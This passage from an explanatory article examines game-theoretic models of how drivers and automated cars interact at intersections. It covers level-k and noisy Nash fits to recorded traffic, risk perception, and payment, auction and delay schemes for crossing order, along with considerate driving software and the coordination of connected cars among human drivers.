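In level-k models, drivers make good choices but reason to a limited depth. A level-0 driver follows a simple rule without considering how others reason. A level-1 driver assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and chooses the best reply, a level-2 driver assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on. If level-0 drivers in the two-car game always go, the levels are:

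| Level | Expects the other driver to | Chooses to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no expectation | go |
| 1 | go | yield |
| 2 | yield | go |
| 3 | go | yield |

Each driver chooses the best response to the opponent they assume they face. When a level-1 driver meets a level-2 driver, the level-1 driver yields and the level-2 driver goes, which is a Nash equilibrium. But two level-1 drivers both wait, and two level-2 drivers collide.

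Adding levels of reasoning doesn't solve this, because the choices keep alternating from one level to the next. It does help in the earlier timing example, where each extra level is like another round of iterated best response and brings the cars closer to the equilibrium.

The predictions depend heavily on how level-0 drivers are assumed to behave. If they always yielded, every choice in the table would reverse. Sarkar and colleagues doubt that human drivers would follow only the simple rules that researchers often use for this level.

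*Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) combines level-k reasoning with quantal response and infers each driver's level from their movements. The method starts with all levels equally likely. After each movement, it multiplies each level's probability by the probability that a driver at that level would have moved that way, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

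Tian and colleagues used recorded traffic to estimate drivers' cost functions together with their levels of reasoning. Their method explained the driving better than one that assigned each driver the role of leader or follower in advance. This comparison supports modeling drivers with varying depths of reasoning rather than fixed roles, but it doesn't measure how far drivers depart from a Nash equilibrium.

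### Recorded turns at real intersections

Sarkar and Czarnecki compared noisy Nash and level-k models using drone recordings of 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians at a busy intersection with traffic lights in Waterloo, Canada. They focused on drivers turning left or right, who often have to find a gap in other traffic much as they would at an unsignalised intersection.

Each second, their program set up a game covering the next five seconds. Drivers first chose a manoeuvre, such as turning or waiting, and then a trajectory to carry it out. The researchers tested 25 models from three families: level-0 drivers, a mixture of level-0 and level-1 drivers, and drivers who play a pure Nash equilibrium but make mistakes. In the mixture models, each level made up about half the drivers.

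The noisy Nash models predicted drivers' manoeuvres best overall. In these models, the probability of a manoeuvre is proportional to e^(−λL), where L is how much the driver loses by choosing it instead of an equilibrium manoeuvre. They predicted well only in versions where drivers imagine several possible trajectories for each of the other vehicles. With only one trajectory per vehicle, the noisy Nash model predicted worse than all the others.

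The fit also varied more between situations than between models. For example, drivers came closer to the predictions when they were already turning right. When they accelerated or braked hard, a level-0 model fitted better on average than noisy Nash. Sarkar and Czarnecki set the relative importance of progress, other vehicles and pedestrians by hand, so different settings might have changed the ranking of the models.

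Sarkar and colleagues later tested several kinds of model on 1,678 encounters between turning and oncoming vehicles in Canada and Germany. The table gives the percentage of encounters in which the driver's behaviour matched each model.

| Model | Canada, left turns | Canada, right turns | Germany, left turns | Germany, right turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait if it is safe to wait | 82% | 91% | 92% | 82% |
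| Nash, or any action that is safe enough | 69% | 90% | 70% | 53% |
| level-1 reply to drivers with simple rules | 55% | 65% | 51% | 53% |
| Nash, or a similar action within the same manoeuvre | 30% | 45% | 22% | 27% |
| standard level-k with mistakes | 34% | 43% | 38% | 44% |

The percentages aren't fully comparable. The "safe enough" version of Nash accepts many different actions, and it matched drivers only when their safety standards were assumed to be very low, averaging between −0.84 and −0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1. The test for the standard level-k model was stricter, because a match counted only if the model gave the driver's action a probability of at least 50%.

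The simple waiting rule did best even though a driver following it doesn't reason about the other driver's aims. The result fits the priority rule, under which turning drivers generally have to give way to oncoming traffic. Letting the oncoming car go first is also a pure Nash equilibrium in the two-car game, so human drivers may often behave as an equilibrium predicts because they follow a rule, without calculating a best reply.

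### Drivers who misjudge risk

Drivers can also depart from the predicted equilibrium because they perceive risks differently. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point, mind losses more than equal gains, and give too much weight to small probabilities. One standard formula replaces a probability p with

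w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ).

With γ = 0.69, Kahneman and Tversky's estimate for losses, a 2% chance counts as about 6%. In the two-car game, A does better by going if B's chance of going is below 1/17, or 5.9%. If the true chance is 2%, A should go, but a driver who treats it as 6% will wait.

A driver who has taken many small gaps without a crash may underestimate the danger. A model therefore needs evidence about how drivers perceive risk at intersections, not only about how people choose between gambles in a laboratory.

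*Human-like Driving Decision at Unsignalized Intersections Based on Game Theory* (Li, Liu and Xiao, 2021) uses prospect theory to convert a measured collision risk into a driver's subjective payoff. In the paper's simulations, 98% of interactions were safe. The simulations tested the controller's safety, so they don't establish that human drivers perceive risk this way.

### How selfish are drivers?

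Drivers may also care about one another's costs. Zhao, Knoop and Wang (2023), in *Microscopic Traffic Modeling Inside Intersections*, include this possibility in a model of how drivers steer and accelerate. Each driver has individual costs, such as for leaving their preferred path or speed, and the model jointly minimises the cost of coming close to another vehicle. Weights on that shared cost represent how selfish or altruistic the drivers are. The calculation also determines the order in which vehicles pass, without a separate rule.

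Zhao and colleagues compared the model with recorded trajectories, allowing for differences between drivers, and report that it accurately reproduced the vehicles' passing order, paths and speeds. This result is consistent with drivers having some concern for others, but doesn't prove that they do.

The timing example illustrates the difficulty. Suppose each driver minimises their own cost plus w times the other's. At the equilibrium, each shifts their arrival by

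2(1 + w) / (3 + 2w) seconds.

Purely selfish drivers (w = 0) shift by 0.67 seconds, and drivers who care equally about both drivers' costs (w = 1) shift by 0.8 seconds, the social optimum. A shift of 0.75 seconds could mean that w is 0.5, or that both drivers are selfish but mind a short gap 1.5 times as much. We couldn't tell which from their movements alone.

Cases where one vehicle would lose more time than the other by waiting are more informative. A car driver who could safely go first but lets a loaded lorry pass gives up 4 seconds to save the lorry 10. If the driver isn't acting out of fear of the lorry, this implies that they give the lorry's delay at least 0.4 times the weight of their own.

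Psychological tests could provide separate evidence. The Leeds experiment recorded social value orientation, a measure of how people weigh their own rewards against others' (Kalantari, 2023, *Data for "Driver-pedestrian interactions at unsignalized crossings"*), but the comparison of game models didn't use it.

Liu, Hang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Drivers' Interaction Ability at Social Scenarios*, use game theory to evaluate drivers rather than to predict their behavior. They compute what rational players with different preferences would do in cooperative and non-cooperative games, then score real drivers by how far their actions differ from those of the rational players. The scores distinguished cautious from aggressive driving in left turns in China and the United States. Such scores can be useful even if no driver plays the equilibrium exactly.

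### When a car expects a human to yield

Engineers can design automated cars to meet the assumptions behind a Nash equilibrium. The cars can exchange their cost functions, run compatible software and use the same rule to select an equilibrium. An equilibrium can therefore be a good target for a group of automated cars even if it poorly predicts how a human driver among them will behave.

The danger is greatest when a car goes because a model predicts that the human will yield. In the two-car game, going is worthwhile only if the human also goes in fewer than 1 in 17 encounters, or fewer than 1 in about 1,667 if a collision counts as a loss of 10,000 seconds. A model that predicts human choices correctly 80% or even 90% of the time is far from accurate enough to justify going based on its prediction alone.

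The case where Lian and colleagues' two models disagree shows how this could happen. Suppose an automated car turning left accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, as in the Nash solution, expecting the oncoming driver to brake. If the oncoming driver instead accelerates at the same rate, both cars will reach the conflict point after about 4.4 seconds, only 0.13 seconds apart. The automated car could still avoid a crash by noticing early that the other driver isn't braking, but not if it keeps assuming that the driver will brake.

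The opposite mistake is less dangerous but still causes delays. If the automated car predicts that a human driver will go first and the human waits, both stop. Both may then start moving at the same time.

Sarkar and colleagues propose a planner that starts with several possible types of human driver, including drivers who follow simple rules, level-1 drivers and drivers who play approximate equilibria, each with different safety standards. As the human moves, the planner rules out the types that don't fit. It then chooses the action with the best worst-case result across the remaining types. This is less cautious than preparing for every physically possible movement, which could leave the car waiting indefinitely.

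In simulations of a car merging before an intersection and another pulling out of a parking space, this planner and the level-1 model succeeded more often than the equilibrium models. Results were less stable when a car had to finish a left turn as the light changed. Success then depended largely on the turning driver having low safety standards, because cautious drivers could get stuck in the intersection.

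The planner needs enough computing time to consider several possibilities. If it can predict only one trajectory for each other vehicle, Sarkar and Czarnecki recommend a level-0 or level-1 model over noisy Nash.

Engineers can look for these failures in simulation before a car shares the road with human drivers. *Game Theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network* describes simulated traffic with a range of driving styles, used to test two automated-driving controllers and tune one of them. The simulated drivers must sometimes go when they would yield at equilibrium, or the tests won't show whether a controller depends on them yielding.

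## Can rules, payments or shared concern make self-interested vehicles efficient?

A designer can change the game so that the efficient outcome becomes an equilibrium, which drivers can reach without acting against their own interests. Economists call this mechanism design. In the junction-blocking game, entering saves a driver 2 minutes and delays the other driver by 5. A charge for entering, like the fine discussed earlier, therefore deters entry if it is worth more than 2 minutes to the driver. The table shows the costs in minutes when the charge is worth 3.

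| A | B | Cost to A | Cost to B | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| holds back | holds back | 10 | 10 | yes |
| enters | holds back | 11 | 15 | no |
| holds back | enters | 15 | 11 | no |
| enters | enters | 16 | 16 | no |

Entering now leaves a driver 1 minute worse off than holding back, whatever the other driver does, so both hold back and neither pays the charge.

If drivers differed in how much time they could save by entering, a charge worth 5 minutes, the delay a blocker causes the other driver, would work better than one worth 3 minutes. A driver who could save 4 minutes would pay the 3-minute charge and block the junction, adding a minute to the total delay. With a 5-minute charge, drivers would enter only if they saved more time than the other driver lost.

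To set such a charge in money, the designer has to know what a minute is worth to each driver. Other schemes require knowing when each driver wants to cross. Drivers may gain by lying about either, so a scheme has to work even when they report whatever benefits them.

### Reporting a passing time

*Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments* analyses a first-come, first-served rule for two connected vehicles. Each vehicle reports when it wants to cross, and a roadside manager lets the one with the earlier time go first. A coin toss settles ties. Vehicles must cross at exactly their assigned time, which stops a distant driver from reserving an immediate crossing.

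Suppose cars A and B both have a target crossing time 10 seconds from now but must cross 2 seconds apart. As in the earlier timing example, each car's cost is the square of the difference between its target and actual crossing times.

| Reported times | Crossing times | Cost to first car | Cost to second car | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both 10 s (the truth) | 10 s and 12 s | 0 | 4 | 4 |
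| A 9.9 s, B 10 s | 9.9 s and 11.9 s | 0.01 | 3.61 | 3.62 |
| both 9 s | 9 s and 11 s | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If both cars report truthfully, either can secure first place with almost no loss by reporting a slightly earlier time. The other can then report an even earlier one. This stops when both report 9 seconds, because crossing before then would be worse for a car than going second at 11 seconds.

False reports therefore halve the social cost. The manager never schedules a car before the time it reports, so when both cars are truthful, the second must make the whole adjustment. When both report 9 seconds, they share the adjustment equally, which is the social optimum.

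The cars may do worse if one can't arrive early. Suppose B can't reach the crossing before 9.6 seconds. There are then several equilibria, with A crossing at 9 seconds or any later time before 9.6. If A crosses at 9.5, its penalty is only 0.25 but B's is 2.25, while if A crosses at 9, each car's penalty is 1. B can push A towards 9 by reporting a time too early for B to meet, expecting A to report an even earlier one.

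The researchers propose a rule to remove this guesswork. Each vehicle reports its earliest possible and preferred times, and a computer then submits the requests that produce the equilibrium with the lowest social cost. They state that this rule is strategy-proof, meaning no vehicle can gain by giving false information.

However, the rule's formula gives a counterexample. Suppose A prefers to cross at 10 seconds and B at 11, and both can arrive well before then. If both report their preferences truthfully, the rule schedules them at 9.5 and 11.5 seconds, at a cost of 0.25 each. If A claims to prefer 10.5 seconds, the rule schedules them at 9.75 and 11.75. A's true cost falls to 0.06, and B's rises to 0.56.

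The proof relies on the revelation principle, which converts an equilibrium into a rule under which honesty is an equilibrium. But the principle applies only when each vehicle's strategy depends solely on its own information, and here the equilibrium requests also depend on the other vehicle's times. Honesty is still best in some cases, such as when both vehicles prefer the same time and can arrive early enough. The analysis covers only two vehicles and includes no simulations.

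### Paying vehicles to wait

Lin and Jabari (2020) propose in *Pay for intersection priority* that connected vehicles trade time for money. Each vehicle sends a controller its value of time, the amount its occupants would pay to save an hour. The controller looks for a change to the crossing order in which the time gained is worth more than the time lost. Vehicles that gain time then pay those that lose it.

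To set the payment, Lin and Jabari assume that without a deal, a coin toss would decide between the old order and the new one. They choose the payment that makes both groups gain equally compared with the coin toss. If G is the value of the time that the winners save and L is the value of the time that the losers lose, their equations simplify to a payment of

(G + L) / 4.

Each winner pays in proportion to its gain, and each loser receives a share in proportion to its loss.

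In the example of the car and the lorry, suppose a second is worth the same to both drivers and the old order sends the car first. Sending the lorry first saves it 10 seconds and delays the car by 4, so the lorry driver pays the monetary value of 3.5 seconds.

| Arrangement | Cost to car | Cost to lorry | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| car goes first | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| coin toss | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| lorry goes first and pays | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 |

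Both vehicles end up 1.5 seconds better off than with a coin toss, but the car would still be better off going first. In the earlier Shapley value example, the lorry paid 7 seconds' worth because the car would have gone first without an agreement. The size of a fair payment therefore depends on who had priority before the trade, which the trade can't determine.

Lin and Jabari simulated a four-way intersection with three lanes on each approach, using at least 54,000 vehicles for each scenario and an average value of time of €14.10 per hour. In time and money combined, most vehicles did better on average than under first come, first served. The benefit grew with traffic and with the vehicle's value of time.

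They also simulated an auction in which winners pay the operator the second-highest bid. At up to 1,200 vehicles per hour, vehicles did worse on average in the auction than under first come, first served. The auction did better in heavier traffic, but direct payments between vehicles outperformed it at every volume. In a simulation of a road with four sets of traffic lights, adding payments to coordinated lights also lowered average losses.

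#### Lying, blocking and opting out

Vehicles always gained by exaggerating their value of time when there were no payments. With payments, a vehicle that lied while the others were honest generally lost, because exaggerating risks paying more for time than it is worth to the driver, and understating risks selling time too cheaply.

A driver who knows the other vehicle's value of time can still gain by lying. If the lorry's driver reports half the true value, the lorry appears to save only 5 seconds' worth. That still exceeds the car's loss of 4, so the lorry goes first but pays 2.25 instead of 3.5. Lying is riskier among strangers, because a report that is too low could lose the lorry its place.

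Lin and Jabari also tested whether a driver could make money by stopping at the intersection and collecting payments for waiting. The driver lost out in every case, with values of time from $1 to $40 per hour and traffic from 100 to 900 vehicles per hour per lane. A queue built up behind the stopped vehicle, so its side of the intersection won priority more often, and then the vehicle had to pay.

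Vehicles that don't take part are a bigger problem. The controller values their time at zero, so it can make them wait without compensation. Average losses rose significantly as fewer vehicles took part.

Payments may also be unfair. Lin and Jabari object that auctions can widen the gap between rich and poor, because richer people can pay more to save time. Their own scheme pays the people who wait, but poorer drivers would probably still wait more. A low-paid driver who is late for work may need to save a minute as badly as a richer driver but can't offer as much for it. Other researchers have proposed auctions that use free credits instead of money, but Lin and Jabari consider these too complicated for everyday travel.

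### An auction without money

*GAMEOPT+* (Suriyarachchi, Chandra and colleagues, 2024) uses an auction to set the crossing order and an optimiser to set the speeds. A vehicle's bid is a weighted sum of its closeness to the intersection in time, its closeness in distance, its waiting time and its driver's assertiveness. On an illustrative assertiveness scale of 1 to 10, emergency vehicles can bid from 7 to 10 and ordinary cars from 1 to 5. The highest bidder goes first. A high bidder behind a low bidder in the same lane transfers part of its bid to the vehicle in front.

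The central computer tries several sets of weights, which can produce different crossing orders. For each order, it calculates speeds that keep vehicles close to the speed limit without much acceleration or braking, then chooses the order that does this best. The calculation takes less than 10 milliseconds and repeats every 100 milliseconds.

Suriyarachchi and colleagues simulated a multi-lane, four-way intersection with 2,000 to 10,000 vehicles per hour. They compared their method with well-tuned traffic lights and with a stop-sign system that served vehicles in order of arrival.

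| Measure | Compared with traffic lights | Compared with stop signs |
|---|---|---|
| vehicles crossing per minute | about 25% more | about 137% more |
| average time spent near the intersection | about 70% less | about 83% less |
| fuel use | about 50% less | about 80% less |

Emergency vehicles spent about 75% less time near the intersection than with traffic lights. The method performed just as well when one road carried four times as much traffic as the other, while about 20% fewer vehicles crossed under the fixed-time lights.

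These gains come from the auction and the optimiser together, so they don't show how much the auction contributes. The simulation also assumed instant, perfect communication and vehicles that followed their assigned speeds.

Suriyarachchi and colleagues argue that honest bidding is each vehicle's best strategy, but this depends on the winner paying. Suppose two vehicles bid for first place, which saves 4 seconds. The first values each second at 1 unit, and the second values it at 2 and bids honestly. If the first vehicle outbid the second, it would pay 8 units under the auction's formula for a saving worth 4 to it, so it has no reason to exaggerate.

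In *GAMEOPT+*, however, the payment represents the risk of moving early. No money is collected, so the method doesn't favour people who can afford to pay. But unless going first is risky enough to replace the payment, drivers can go sooner, without penalty, by claiming to be more assertive than they are. Roadside sensors could check a vehicle's distance, speed and waiting time, but not how much its driver wants to go first.

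### Delays instead of tolls

*Controlling Traffic without Tolls* (Kosay, Saltan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also works without payments. It changes the order in which vehicles cross intersections to influence the routes drivers choose across a city, not to find the most efficient order at any one intersection.

Each vehicle sends a request to cross, and the roadside computer generally serves earlier requests first. A city-wide planner adjusts each request's recorded time according to the vehicle's route. If too many drivers use one route, the planner can make their requests appear later, so they wait longer at intersections and some switch to other routes.

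Kosay and colleagues first tested the idea on a small network with three routes, including a shortcut that added to congestion on two shared roads. Without intervention, 17% of drivers took the shortcut, and the average cost was 2. When the planner added a delay of 0.2 at each of the shortcut's two intersections, nobody took it, and the average cost fell to 1.87, the lowest possible. As with the charge for blocking a junction, the threat was enough, and no driver incurred the delay.

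They then used a standard model of the roads in Sioux Falls, with 24 intersections and 76 road links, and estimated the delays at each intersection from traffic simulations.

| Intervention | Total travel time, in millions of minutes | Share of the efficiency gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8.04 | 0% |
| delays of up to 30 seconds at each intersection | 7.89 | 51.3% |
| delays of up to 2 minutes at each intersection | 7.84 | 71.1% |
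| best possible routes | 7.75 | 100% |

The gap was small, with a price of anarchy of about 1.04, so closing 71.1% of it reduced total travel time by about 2.5%.

Kosay and colleagues point out that tolls can be unfair to less wealthy drivers. Delays avoid this problem, but they waste the time of anyone who stays on the delayed route, whereas a city can spend toll revenue on something useful. The planner also can't tell apart drivers who have followed the same route so far but will later split up, unless they truthfully report where they are going. Kosay and colleagues leave partial compliance and traffic that includes human-driven cars to future work.

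### Software that counts other vehicles' costs

A designer can also change the objective of the driving software itself, so that each vehicle gives some weight to the others' costs. Researchers often describe this weight by social value orientation, the psychological measure recorded in the Leeds experiment. Calderone and Oishi (2024), in *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria*, express it as an angle θ. In a game between two vehicles, each minimises

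cos θ × (its own cost) + sin θ × (the other vehicle's cost).

At 0°, a vehicle considers only its own cost, and at 90° it considers only the other vehicle's. At 45°, it weighs the two costs equally.

*Game-Theoretic Intention-Aware Planning For Autonomous Vehicles* (Seferlis, 2023) extends the formula to more vehicles by adding up the costs of all the others. If every vehicle has an angle of 45°, each minimises the social cost multiplied by a constant. The social optimum is then a Nash equilibrium, as it is whenever all players share one cost.

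Smaller angles can be enough. In the junction-blocking game, entering saves a driver 2 minutes but delays the other driver by 5. The driver therefore holds back if they weight the other driver's time more than 0.4 times as heavily as their own, which corresponds to an angle above about 22°.

Too much concern for others can be as wasteful as too little. In the timing example, where a gap of less than 2 seconds is uncomfortable rather than impossible, the results are:

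| Angle for both cars | Each car's shift | Gap | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.67 s | 1.33 s | 1.78 |
| 22.5° | 0.74 s | 1.48 s | 1.64 |
| 45° | 0.80 s | 1.60 s | 1.60 |
| 67.5° | 0.87 s | 1.74 s | 1.65 |
| just under 90° | almost 1 s | almost 2 s | almost 2.00 |

Near 90°, each car makes a large adjustment to spare the other a short gap and ignores its own discomfort, so both end up worse off than two selfish cars would. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) likewise reports that the best angle for automated vehicles lies between purely selfish and purely altruistic.

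Even 45° doesn't guarantee the best outcome, because there are still two equilibria when the car and the lorry both minimise their total delay. When the car goes first, the total is 10 seconds. If only the car changes its action, both yield and the total rises to 18 seconds. If only the lorry changes its action, they collide. They could therefore remain in this less efficient order even though both would prefer the lorry to go first. They still need a rule, or software that picks the equilibrium with the lowest total.

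Calderone and Oishi identify another risk. In games with quadratic costs, some combinations of angles make the equilibrium unbounded, meaning the calculated actions grow without limit. A real car can only accelerate or brake so hard, but a controller near such a combination could command extreme manoeuvres. Before raising the angle, designers should therefore check how it changes the equilibrium.

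#### Who would choose considerate software?

Suppose the owners of the two cars in the timing example can choose between selfish software, set to 0°, and considerate software, set to 45°. The table gives the resulting costs, excluding any satisfaction an owner gets from being considerate.

| A's software | B's software | Cost to A | Cost to B | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| considerate | considerate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
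| considerate | selfish | 1.25 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| selfish | considerate | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| selfish | selfish | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.78 |

Choosing between selfish and considerate software is a prisoner's dilemma. Selfish software is better for its owner whatever the other owner chooses, but both would be better off if both chose considerate software. Considerate software therefore moves the conflict of interest from driving to the choice of software. A regulator could resolve this conflict by requiring a minimum angle for all cars. If inspectors could test the software, this requirement would be easier to enforce than rules about individual manoeuvres.

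In *Sharing is Caring* (Buckman, Pierson and colleagues, 2019), a central coordinator receives information about how willing each vehicle is to help others. It starts with the order of arrival and swaps vehicles to reduce the total delay, provided each vehicle's own utility rises. For example, if the second car in the order has to wait for the first to clear but the third doesn't, swapping the second and third lets two cars cross at once.

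The method respects people's preferences, but it may rely heavily on the most generous drivers. If a swap makes one vehicle wait to save others time, only a driver who values the others' time will accept it. A driver who claims to be selfish could avoid such swaps while still benefiting from other drivers' generosity.

An automated car can also try to estimate the angles of the drivers around it. Seferlis's planner computes an equilibrium from its current estimates, then revises them as the other vehicles move. In simulated merges and uncontrolled intersections, its average prediction error approached zero. But the simulated vehicles followed the same kind of model as the planner, so the test doesn't show that one angle can capture a human driver's behaviour.

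### Connected cars among human drivers

Designers can't program human drivers to be considerate, and many human-driven cars can't send bids or receive crossing times. Connected cars can instead cooperate with each other and treat human drivers as self-interested. *A Game-Theoretic Framework of Interaction and Cooperative Driving for CAVs* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to unsignalised intersections.

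The connected cars act together as the leader in a Stackelberg game, and each human driver is a follower. An account of the method on the project's website, *A Game-based Framework for Cooperative Driving at Mixed Un-signalized Intersections*, explains how it chooses the cars' actions:

1. For each joint action that the connected cars could take, the program predicts each human driver's best reply, based on safety, speed and comfort.
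2. It rules out actions that would break fixed safety limits.
3. It chooses the joint action that gives the connected cars the highest total reward.
4. As the human drivers move, it updates the weights that it uses to predict their behaviour.

The plan must also satisfy individual rationality, a standard condition in cooperative games that no member does worse in the group than alone. This gives each connected car a reason to take part.

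Cui and colleagues report a success rate 35% to 55% better than that of reinforcement learning methods in which each vehicle learns independently, such as I-PPO. Compared with methods that enforce strict safety guarantees, their method raised the average speed of all vehicles by 0.1 to 0.6 metres per second without making them less safe. The connected cars' average speed rose by 0.7 to 1.7 metres per second.

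The human-driven cars therefore probably gained less than the connected ones, and some may have slowed down. This follows from the method's objective, which counts only the connected cars' rewards. In the timing example, a leader likewise reduced its own cost by leaving more of the adjustment to the follower, and the total cost rose. If the connected cars also gave some weight to the human drivers' costs, they would have less reason to leave the adjustment to those drivers.

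Other designs predict human drivers' behavior differently. *Cooperative Driving of Connected Autonomous Vehicles in Heterogeneous Mixed Traffic* (2023) combines a cooperative game among connected cars with a level-k model of human drivers, in which drivers reason only a limited number of steps ahead. In three sets of simulations, the connected cars could coordinate with different kinds of human driver in dense traffic. *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic* (2026) uses a potential game and includes a field test.

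Cui and colleagues also tested their method in a driving simulator, where three people with different driving styles each drove one car through an intersection with three connected cars. The researchers conclude that the method is practical, but three drivers are too few to show how often people would respond as predicted, or whether they would learn to exploit cars that always avoid a collision.
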